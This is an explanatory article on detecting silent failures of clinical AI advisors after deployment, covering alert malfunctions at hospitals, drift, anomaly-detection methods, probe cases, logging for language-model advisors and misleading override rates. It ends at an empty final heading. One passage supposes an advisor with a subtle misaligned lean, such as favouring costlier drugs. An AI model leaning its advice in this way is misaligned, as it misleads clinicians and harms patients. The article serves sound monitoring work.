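# Detecting silent failures of AI advisors after deployment in institutions

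## What a silent failure of an AI advisor is

An AI advisor is software that recommends, warns, ranks or drafts, while a person makes the final decision. For example, a program might read a patient's test results and suggest an antibiotic, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. Banks, courts and welfare offices also use such advisors. Many failures are easy to see, such as a frozen screen or a suggestion of penicillin for a patient with a known penicillin allergy. A silent failure occurs when the advisor, or the way people use it, makes decisions worse for a sustained period and the institution's ordinary checks do not reveal it. The antibiotic program might keep suggesting a drug that local bacteria now resist, so that a few more patients each month need a second course and their doctors attribute it to bad luck.

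The Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports*, from the Pennsylvania agency that collects hospitals' safety reports, describes a simple case. At around 10 p.m. on a Sunday, a nurse reported that her pager was not receiving heart-monitor alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. It had worked when she came on shift at 7 p.m. She sent it a test page, which did not arrive, then tested the other nurses' pagers on her unit and found that none worked. She posted a nurse to watch the central monitor and asked the nursing supervisor about the rest of the hospital. The alarms had failed in every unit, but no other unit had reported the problem because none had noticed it. Engineers restarted the system, and the alarms were working again by 12:30 a.m.

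This outage was not a silent failure in the full sense, because a pager gives no advice and the outage lasted five and a half hours at most. But it was hard to detect for the same reason, since a nurse carrying a broken pager gets no pages, just as she would on a quiet night. This nurse had a patient whose heart should have been setting off alarms, and she sent a page that she knew should arrive. People who rely on an AI advisor often have no such outside evidence and no test with a known answer.

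### The terms

Hospitals used computer advice long before anyone called it AI. In medicine it is called clinical decision support, which is software in a patient record system that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations, using fixed rules or learned models. A typical example is a reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for an eye examination. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, from the US government's office for health information technology, also counts order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for one condition) and note templates.

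An override is a user's recorded decision to dismiss an alert or not follow a recommendation. For example, a doctor overrides a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when she dismisses it because she thinks the patient's fever has another cause. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said, "The sepsis flag I often disagree with."

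An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness, such as a bleed after a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens the patient's blood thinner. A wrong decision does not always cause an adverse event. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US agency for healthcare research, uses "near miss" for an error that does no harm, through luck or because somebody catches it in time.

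Judging a decision wrong requires a reference standard, which is the judgment or test result taken as the right answer when advice is scored. For an advisor that classifies a mole as harmless, the reference standard might be the laboratory report on the tissue. Often no such test exists, and the standard is the judgment of a panel of doctors. Such judgments are not fully reliable. According to PSNet, even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event took place.

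Drift is change over time in the cases an advisor sees, or in how those cases relate to the right answer. A hospital that opens a children's ward causes drift in an advisor built on the records of adults. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate three forms. Write X for what the advisor sees of a case and Y for the right answer:

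- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. The patients get younger, but a given set of symptoms still means what it meant.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Flu season arrives, and more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms.
- In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. A new guideline makes a different treatment right for the same patient.

Concept drift is the awkward one for a hospital that watches only its incoming patients, since nothing about them has changed.

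### Four kinds of failure

Advice can stop appearing, as the pager alarms did. For example, a rule that warns of a dangerous drug combination might stop working, and clinicians would take the lack of a warning to mean that the prescription is safe. Alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston once stopped in this way. PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, which summarises a set of case studies and a survey of hospitals' chief medical informatics officers, describes malfunctions at nearly all health systems. These malfunctions have ordinary causes, such as a software update, a changed code for a laboratory test, a rule switched off by accident or a fault in a connected system.

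An AI advisor can also keep giving advice that becomes less accurate because patients, practice or software have changed. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call the slow form of this "AI aging", and it may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. They describe seven models for predicting acute kidney injury that researchers followed over nine years. The models kept ranking patients correctly by risk, but the probabilities they gave moved away from the true rates. A doctor who glanced at the ranked list would still see the sickest patients at the top and notice nothing wrong, but a rule such as "treat above 20% risk" would now select too many or too few people. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) also lists new instructions, tools and record templates as causes, so a ward that redesigns its admission form may change the advice without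 meaning to.

A silent failure can develop even when the advisor stays as good as it was, because staff may check fewer of its recommendations over time and accept wrong advice they would once have caught. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model commented on the clinicians' notes. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and judged that the clinicians had adopted them fully in 25 and partly in 42, together more than half. The study covers only three months and has no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show whether the clinicians were becoming less vigilant. An advisor can also fail silently and still do good on balance, as this tool helped to remove risks from the clinicians' own notes in 118 visits.

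The hardest kind to notice is subtle misalignment, a consistent lean in the advice towards something other than what the user or patient needs. The lean is too small or too plausible to show in single cases. For example, an advisor might name the more expensive drug slightly more often when either of two drugs would do, and each suggestion would be defensible. Accuracy scores can miss a lean even when it produces real errors, because they don't measure their direction. An advisor that wrongly sends 20 patients home has the same error count as one that wrongly sends 10 home and wrongly admits 10. Accuracy scores can also miss a narrowing in the range of advice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

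These failures need separate tests. A daily count of alerts would show if the advice had stopped, but the count could stay level while the advice got worse or became biased, or while staff stopped checking it.

### Why ordinary checks miss them

Hospitals have checks such as complaints, incident reports, outcome statistics and review by experienced colleagues. Most of these depend on someone seeing a bad result and tracing it back to its cause, and the result may come very late. PSNet describes a case in which a physician made only a limited examination of a man with rectal bleeding and reassured him. Twenty-two months later, the man had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. If software had suggested the reassurance, it could have given the same advice about other patients for nearly two years before this result came in.

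Bad advice often leads to no bad result. Follow-up in the Kenyan clinics found no adverse outcomes from the harmful recommendations. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial by the same group with 9,691 patients. Experts who rated 2,000 of the visits were more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the advisor (odds ratio 1.71). Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the advisor and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Since the improvement that experts saw did not clearly change short-term outcomes, a decline of the same size probably would not either.

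An AI advisor's failure can also go unnoticed because the decision is recorded under a person's name. When a doctor follows wrong advice, the chart shows a doctor's order. US rules depend on the clinician making the decision. To avoid regulation as a medical device, decision-support software must, among other conditions, let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on it (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a hypothetical missed cancer in which a review concludes that the clinician would not have made the error without the AI, and reprimands her for deferring to it. Having found a human failing, the institution may not investigate further.

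The same thing has happened outside medicine. Bajaj describes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which reported false accounting discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not an AI advisor, but the Post Office treated its output as true and blamed the people running the branches.

Incident reports have the same weakness. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals missed about half of the harm events among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. When staff do file a report, they may not know that AI played a part, or may not mention it. Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) found very few Pennsylvania reports that named AI as a cause, and warned that the true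 number could be higher for these reasons.

Finally, nobody sees what would have happened without the advice. Suppose an advisor warns of sepsis, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well. The warning may have saved the patient's life, or the patient may never have had sepsis, and the record may look the same either way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how a successful intervention prevents the event that would have shown the prediction to be right. Bad advice is also hard to detect for this reason. If the advisor persuades a doctor not to order a scan, the chart doesn't show that she would have ordered one.

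Among 36 AI incidents in verifiable public sources, Bajaj classed 53% as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. This is a rough figure from a single author, and it covers only failures that somebody eventually found. Bajaj also distinguishes structural blindness, where no signal available to the institution could reveal the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. Most of the deployment failures in the larger set that Bajaj examined were incidental. That fits a finding quoted by Dolin and colleagues that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

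### The example hospital

A silent failure can be large for an institution and invisible to everyone who works there. Take an invented hospital, the example hospital, with 500 clinicians who make 100,000 decisions a year with an AI advisor. At first 4.0% of their final decisions are wrong by the reference standard. Then the advisor begins to fail, and the share rises to 4.5%. The extra wrong decisions in a year number

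100,000 × (0.045 − 0.040) = 500,

or one per clinician.

Each clinician makes 200 advised decisions a year. About 8 of them are wrong before the failure and about 9 after it, but the number varies by chance. If errors occur independently, its standard deviation is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, so a year with 5 wrong decisions or 11 is unremarkable. About 41% of clinicians will have 9 or more wrong decisions in a given year while the advisor works properly, and about 55% will after it fails. A clinician therefore couldn't tell from her own tally for the year whether the advisor had failed. She would need about 30 years of perfectly scored decisions before the excess errors reached twice the standard deviation of her total.

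A head of department is little better at noticing the change. Twenty clinicians would together make 180 wrong decisions a year instead of 160, and chance alone would bring a total that high in about 6% of normal years. The signal is strong only for the hospital as a whole, where the yearly total rises from 4,000 to 4,500 and the standard deviation is about 62. Anyone who knew that total would spot the change at once, but nobody knows it because no one has compared most of the 100,000 decisions with a reference standard.

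### Evidence from medicine, and newer advisors

Most of what researchers know about such failures comes from hospitals. Hospitals have used computer advice for decades, keep patient records that others can read later, and have working definitions of harm. They also have an established method for finding harm, in which two clinicians independently review the same chart. Few other institutions that use advisors have anything comparable, but the reasons failures stay hidden are not specific to medicine. For example, a bank that refuses a sound borrower never learns that the loan would have been repaid.

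A greater worry is that much of the evidence is old and concerns alerts with fixed rules, whereas many newer advisors are language models, which produce free text. Older alerts have a definite trigger. ONC divides them into those that respond to data, such as a laboratory value, and reminders that appear at a set time. In the first Kenyan study, a clinician had to press a button and choose one of four prompts, and the reply came back as text. Clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of consultations, and by the last month the share was about 41% at one clinic and 81% at another. Without a fixed trigger, it is hard to know how much advice to expect, and so to notice when some is missing. Free text also makes overrides harder to identify. Dismissing an alert leaves a click in a log, but the Kenyan reviewers had to read each clinician's final notes to judge whether they incorporated the advice. The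 two kinds of advisor do overlap, since the version in the later trial also raised red alerts for serious concerns.

The larger difference is who controls the software. A hospital that writes its own alert rules can at least find out who changed them. A language model often runs on an outside provider's computers, and the provider can update it without the hospital's knowledge. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, the same radiology examination questions some months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) points out that clinicians also change their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model.

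All this makes a single bad recommendation hard to investigate. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) observes that the output may depend on the prompt, hidden instructions and the model's settings, and that reviewers sometimes cannot reproduce it. Ordinary safety reports seldom record these details or even the version of the model. A hospital may therefore know that a patient was harmed but be unable to establish what the advisor recommended to the doctor, or whether it would give the same advice today.

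## Check that the advisor runs as it was built

An institution can first check whether its advisor still does what its builders intended. This takes only a record of what the software should do and a record of what it does, not a panel of doctors or a reference standard. Even well-equipped hospitals have lacked one or the other. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), by Adam Wright and colleagues, describes four malfunctions in the record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital had built for itself. Two produced too many alerts, and staff complained almost at once. The other two suppressed alerts, one for more than two years and the other for more than three.

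### Four malfunctions at one hospital

Amiodarone is a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital wanted patients on it to have yearly thyroid tests. Its system showed a reminder if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had no test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Reminders continued for patients already on amiodarone because they kept the old code, but new patients got the new code, which the rule did not recognise. The fault had no visible effect for a year because no reminder was due in the first year of treatment. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. In February 2013 Wright was demonstrating the system when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the rule the next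 day.

This discovery led the team to plot the daily count of all 201 active alerts, and one graph immediately looked wrong. It showed a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, in a state whose law requires regular testing of children. The reminders had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while the matching reminders for children of one, three and four had carried on as usual. Staff had recorded no change to this rule in their manual log since 2006, and a software fault made it impossible to work out the order of changes from the automatic log. The team restored old backup tapes and found two extra conditions in the rule, one for sex and one for smoking status, with no values filled in. The system treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire. An engineer may have meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again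 without a note, and the hospital did not notice when the fault began or ended.

The third malfunction followed a software upgrade. Programmers had tidied the code that handles reminders and expected no change in how it worked, but reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times over. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. The system produced 1,240,017 alerts during the fault, compared with the 380,835 the researchers would have expected. Many users reported the problem immediately.

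The fourth began outside the record system, in a separate service that an alert used to look up which drugs qualified. The alert recommended aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. After a server restart, a database fault made the service return no drugs, so every patient with the disease appeared untreated. Over 19 days the alert fired 94,343 times instead of about 24,751. Users began reporting the problem almost immediately, but the technical teams still took weeks to find the cause.

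### How to count alerts that never appeared

The researchers could count the alerts that fired, but they had to estimate how many should have fired. For each alert they took the days when it was working and fitted a straight line, with an adjustment for weekends, when fewer alerts appear:

expected alerts on day t = a + b × t + c × w

Here a is the starting level, b is the growth per day, and w is 1 on a weekend day and 0 otherwise. They added up the expected alerts over the days of the fault and subtracted the actual ones. For amiodarone this gave

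33,293 − 23,519 = 9,774 missed alerts.

For the lead reminder it gave 176,708, or about 208 a day for 850 days. The number of patients who missed a reminder is much smaller, because the same alert can fire again each time another staff member opens the chart. The estimates also assume that alerts would have kept growing in a straight line, which becomes less certain the longer a fault lasts.

The amiodarone figures also help to explain why nobody spotted the decline. Averaged over the whole period, the model predicted about 28 reminders a day and the system produced about 20. If daily counts varied only by chance, their standard deviation would be about √28, or 5.3, so a day with 20 reminders would be unremarkable. Over 30 days, the predicted total is 840 with a standard deviation of 29, so a drop to 600 would be unmistakable. Real counts vary more than this because one patient can set off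 several alerts, but a slow decline that is hard to see in daily counts can still be obvious in monthly ones.

### Why staff reported the spikes and not the silences

Missing alerts are harder for clinicians to notice than wrong ones. A wrong alert interrupts someone who can see that it is wrong, but to notice a missing alert, a clinician has to remember the rule it was meant to remind them of. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from another hospital, where an outside service that checked whether scans were appropriate lost its connection to the record system for four days. The alert went from more than 1,000 firings a day to none. The hospital received no complaints, but an automated monitor detected the failure.

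Even so, hospitals rely mainly on complaints. The Brigham researchers surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software, and 27 of them had experienced at least one malfunction. When asked how malfunctions had been found, 83% named reports from users, 48% their own use of the system, 31% ongoing tests, and 21% reports on the alerts' performance. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative. The officers could also report only malfunctions that somebody had found, so the survey probably overstates how well complaints work.

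Complaints can fail even when staff notice a fault. At Brigham, users often knew about malfunctions that the software developers and safety leaders didn't know about. A hospital therefore needs ways to find faults without waiting for a complaint to reach the right person.

### List every rule and log every change

The work starts with a list of everything that gives advice, which can be long. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) counted about 3,125 different alerts in the hospital setting at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. About 1,500 of them interrupted the user. When they asked a panel of more than thirty experts about one of these, the panel was unfamiliar with it. The list should therefore name an owner for each rule, someone who knows why the rule exists and which users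 should see its alerts.

It should also record what each rule depends on, because many faults begin outside the rule itself. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes an alert at Oregon Health & Science University that checked whether cancer patients had a recent height measurement, which staff need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. The alert applied to one clinic, listed in the record system as a department, and it stopped when the hospital discontinued that department in the software. Someone had to switch on another alert, for flu vaccination, every autumn. It stayed off for two seasons because the analyst who normally did this was on leave both times.

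New drug products can cause faults too. One hospital's system suggested help with quitting to smokers who were not already taking a stop-smoking drug such as varenicline. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the system automatically added it to its list of stop-smoking drugs, and smokers who used the spray stopped getting the suggestion. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, report that one of them found this fault after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray. They recommend an automatic notice whenever a new drug enters the system, with a flag if it is a new form of an existing drug.

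The second record is a log of changes, which the software should write automatically because the handwritten log at Brigham was incomplete. For each change to a rule, it should show the old and new versions, when the rule was changed, by whom and why. The log should also cover the drug codes, laboratory codes and outside services the rules depend on. An analyst who saw the amiodarone reminder appearing less often could then have found the new amiodarone code in minutes.

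### Plot the counts and test them for anomalies

With the list in place, a hospital can plot how often each alert fires. Kassakian and colleagues did this for 226 rules over five years, a total of 8,300 alert-months (one alert active for one month). An expert checked each graph for anything that didn't fit the alert's history or purpose. A flu alert, for example, should fire more often every winter, and the expert noticed two winters when it had not.

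The expert picked out 21 suspicious alerts. The team then read the build records and work logs and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinical users. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which the hospital's analysts or users had previously identified. They found innocent explanations for eight other alerts, such as an intended change, and the remaining nine were unresolved.

The nine unresolved cases were hard to investigate because the software overwrote a rule's old version whenever someone edited it, and some of the changes were three to five years old. A full investigation would have meant checking every attribute of each rule, which the team did not have the resources to do. Kassakian and colleagues thought the anomalies would have been much easier to explain had someone caught them as they happened. The four confirmed cases amount to about one malfunction a year for a hospital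 with 200 alerts. If all nine unresolved cases were also real, the figure would be nearly four a year.

Looking at hundreds of graphs takes time, so the team also tried control charts, a method from factory quality control. The chart for an alert shows its average count and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If the counts vary only by chance, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that fires 100 times a month on average has limits of about 70 and 130. The team flagged an alert if its counts met any of four conditions:

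- one point outside the limits
- two of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side
- eight or more consecutive points on the same side of the average
- six or more points steadily rising or falling.

The charts worked for 154 of the 226 rules. The rest had no stable period to serve as a baseline. Among those 154, the expert had found 19 anomalies, and the charts flagged 18 of them, along with 44 alerts that the expert had considered normal. The resulting sensitivity of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because it only measures agreement with the expert's judgment. Nobody investigated the alerts that looked normal to the expert, so the number of malfunctions that both methods missed is unknown.

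More elaborate statistical methods are available, and *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compared six of them. Four detect a date when the level or pattern of the counts shifts: the Poisson, Bayesian and hierarchical divisive changepoint models, and E-divisive with medians. A fifth, the autoregressive integrated moving average model, predicts each count from earlier ones and can flag large departures. The sixth, the seasonal hybrid extreme studentized deviate test, allows for regular cycles and then detects outliers. According to *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* (Röchner and Rothlauf, 2023), all six found the known malfunctions in four alerts. That is encouraging, but four alerts with known faults are an easy test. A hospital with 1,500 alerts also needs to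 know how many false alarms each method would raise, and whether it would detect a decline as slow as amiodarone's. A method that keeps updating its baseline from recent weeks may adapt to such a decline instead of flagging it.

The choice of which alerts to inspect matters as much as the statistics. Al Wahsh and colleagues sorted Mayo's alerts by how often they appeared without the user acting on them, and looked for points where the frequency at least doubled or halved. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and three of those were rising sharply. This method quickly finds alerts that waste people's time and contribute to alert fatigue. It would have missed the lead reminder, which would have been at the very bottom of the list while it was not firing, and the amiodarone reminder, which declined too gradually to qualify. A hospital that wants to find missing advice should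 also sort its list from the least frequent alert and investigate every alert that has recently fallen to zero.

One of Mayo's three rising alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Its count rose in April 2023, around when Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The alert also interrupted bedside nurses at one site who felt that the task belonged to infection control. The alert was running as built, but the hospital's rules had changed, so when an alert's count changes, investigators may need to talk with people on the ward as well as look for a bug.

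### Rerun old tests after each update

Counts reveal a fault only after it has affected patients. A hospital can catch some faults sooner with probe cases, which are prepared cases with a known right answer. For the amiodarone reminder, the hospital could invent a patient who has taken the drug for two years and never had a thyroid test, and check that the reminder appears. It could then add a thyroid test from last month to the same patient's record and check that the reminder does not appear. Programmers rerun such cases after a change to make sure that whatever worked before still works, a practice they call regression testing.

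The Brigham researchers recommend that someone other than the rule's author run these tests in the live system after every change to the advice and every major upgrade, on old rules as well as new ones. Testing in the live system matters because rules can break when they are moved into it. In the collection by Wright, Ai and colleagues, 7 of 68 malfunctions arose when staff moved rules from one computer environment to another, and some organisations had a policy against testing in the live environment.

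Kassakian and colleagues doubt that a hospital could test its rules after every change anywhere in its record system, because changes are too frequent. A practical compromise is to run the probe cases automatically every night. Each run should create its test patients afresh, by the same steps a doctor would use. An invented amiodarone patient created before November 2009 would have carried the old drug code, so the reminder would have kept appearing for that patient after it had stopped for real ones.

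Counts and repeated tests can also miss faults that were there from the start, because they mainly reveal changes. Of the 68 malfunctions, 37 had been present since the rule went live. The graph of such a rule may look steady, and the rule will pass the probe cases if its author wrote them from the same mistaken idea. Someone therefore has to compare the rule with the clinical guideline at least once.

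### Apply the same checks to a language model

Most of this also applies to an advisor built on a language model, but the hospital has to record more. An old alert rule is a short piece of logic that an analyst can read. A language model's answer depends on the model, the instructions the software adds to the user's question, and often documents the software retrieves, such as the hospital's own guidelines. The log should keep all of these for every answer.

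| What to record | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | The provider replaces the model or changes a default |
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions | Someone edits a line that affects every answer |
| Retrieved documents and their dates | The search returns an old guideline, or nothing |
| Whether the model answered, refused or returned an error | An update makes the model decline questions about opioid doses |
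| The answer itself, and its length | Warnings disappear as answers get shorter |

Document retrieval deserves particular attention because its failure can go unnoticed. When Brigham's drug classification service failed, the alert misfired so badly that users complained. But if a language model's document search fails, the model may still write a fluent answer from what it learned in training. Users would not notice the difference, and a count of all answers would not show it, but a count of answers with no retrieved document would.

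Clinicians often choose when to consult a language model, so the number of answers may fall because they ask fewer questions. The share of questions that the model answers and the share it refuses are better measures. The example hospital makes about 274 advised decisions a day. Suppose each decision involves one question to a language model, and an update raises the model's refusal rate from 1% to 3%. Weekly refusals would rise from about 19 to about 58. The weekly count normally has a standard deviation of about 4, so the hospital would notice the rise within days.

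Probe cases work too, but a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single wrong answer proves little. The hospital has to compare the share of right answers before and after a change. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each case correctly, its score on 100 cases will vary by about 3 right answers from run to run, so a fall of 3 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. On 1,000 cases, the same fall would mean 30 fewer right answers, while chance variation would be about 10.

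### Why the provider may not notice first

When a service stops altogether, the company behind the model usually finds the fault. Requests to several of Anthropic's Claude models began to fail at 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows a public notice of an investigation seven minutes later. A hospital can't assume that the company will also find faults that only make the model's answers worse.

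From early August to early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and selected lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. But the faults were intermittent and produced a confusing mix of symptoms on a service that runs on three kinds of hardware, and the complaints looked at first like normal variation. The company did not announce that it had identified the causes until 12 September, in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

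A second episode shows in more detail how such faults get past a provider's tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It then released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

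The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it when Anthropic's engineers tried to reproduce it. The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only after the engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt.

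Neither episode involved a new version of the model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's statement that the 2025 problems came from infrastructure bugs alone, and the 2026 changes were in the software around the model. A hospital that logged only the model's name would have seen no change in either case; it would have needed to keep the model's answers to have something to compare. InfoQ (2026) reports that a customer's audit of 6,852 of its own session logs showed the 2026 change in behaviour. Claude Code is a programming tool, and a hospital's advisor would have its own software around the model, but that software can break in the same ways, and the hospital's staff may be the only people able to test it.

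### Advice that arrives on time and is wrong

How much these checks would help the example hospital depends on why its wrong decisions rose from 4.0% to 4.5%. Suppose the advisor stopped giving one kind of warning, which normally appears in 2% of advised decisions, or 2,000 a year. If a quarter of those decisions then went wrong, they would account for all 500 extra errors. At the normal rate of five or six warnings a day, a day without one would occur by chance about once in 240 days, and two such days in a row almost never. A hospital that counted this warning separately would therefore detect the failure within two days, after about three extra errors. If it counted only the total pieces of advice, normally 274 a day, it would need about 12 weeks for the shortfall to reach three standard deviations.

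Suppose the advisor still gives 274 pieces of advice a day, but slightly more of them are wrong. The counts do not change, the log contains no edits, and refusals stay at 1%. The hospital could watch these graphs for years without learning anything about its 500 errors. Simple alert rules can fail in this way too. In 14 of the 68 malfunctions that Wright, Ai and colleagues collected, the alert appeared for the right patients at the right time but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action.

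## Read override rates and alert fatigue correctly

Clinicians may still catch and override wrong advice that arrives on time, and record systems usually log these overrides. The override rate, the share of advice that users override, is therefore easy to calculate. It is also easy to misread, since users may override advice because it is wrong or because they have stopped reading it.

### How often clinicians override alerts

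Much of the research concerns drug interaction alerts, which warn that two of a patient's drugs may be harmful together. In the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the studies measured patient outcomes. A hospital with an 80% override rate is therefore typical, but it could be very safe or very unsafe.

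Some of this variation comes from the type of alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, compared 23 studies in which reviewers had usually checked overrides against guidelines and patient records. The reviewers judged 63% to 100% of overrides appropriate for drug allergy alerts, but only 14% to 57% for alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%.

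Hospitals also differ in what they count as an override. In the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, an alert is a line of text that a doctor can ignore without clicking anything. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae et al., 2022) examined 382 of these alerts. According to the log, doctors overrode 200 and changed their order after the other 182. But the patients' records showed that many doctors had removed the order and then prescribed the same thing again. When the researchers counted an alert as overridden if the same prescription reappeared within 48 hours, the total rose to 355. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that seemed to have worked therefore had not changed what the doctor prescribed.

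### Two systems with the same override rate

An override rate doesn't measure whether the advice was right, even if every override is counted correctly. Suppose two systems each give 100 pieces of advice, and reviewers later decide which pieces the clinician should have followed.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 20 | 5 |
| Right advice, overridden | 0 | 55 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 0 | 15 |
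| Wrong advice, overridden | 80 | 25 |
| **Override rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Correct responses** | **100%** | **30%** |

System A gives a lot of bad advice, but its users reject all of it and follow all the good advice. System B gives better advice, but its users respond wrongly to most of it. A hospital that reviewed only the overrides in system B would find the 55 pieces of good advice that clinicians rejected, but not the 15 pieces of bad advice that they followed.

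The override rate combines three quantities. If p is the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that users override, and w the share of wrong advice that they override, then

override rate = p × r + (1 − p) × w.

For system A this is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and for system B it is 0.6 × 0.917 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.80. The log records only the total, and many combinations of p, r and w produce the same total.

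The Seoul alerts mostly resembled system A and slightly resembled system B. Reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 alerts to be right for the patient. They approved of 92.4% of the doctors' responses, mainly because the doctors had overridden 340 wrong alerts. But the doctors had followed only 13 of the 28 right ones. Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so the hospital's alerts as a whole may be right more often.

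A rising override rate can accompany better decisions. Two studies in the review by Poly and colleagues cover intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital before and after it replaced its own record system with a commercial one. Between 2009 and 2011, clinicians overrode 74% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers approved of 27% of those overrides. In 2016 and 2017, clinicians overrode 97%, and reviewers approved of 87.5%. The commercial system had added alerts about potassium and other electrolytes, most of them unimportant, and these made up half of the kidney overrides in the later study. Someone watching only the override rate might have concluded that the staff had become careless.

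Alerts about drugs for older patients changed in the opposite direction. Their override rate was 87% in the earlier study and 2.3% in the later one, but reviewers approved of only 3 of the 21 later overrides they examined. The two studies didn't cover exactly the same alerts, so the size of these changes is uncertain. But within the later study, these alerts had by far the lowest override rate of any type and the smallest share of overrides that reviewers approved of.

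### What happens after a bad override

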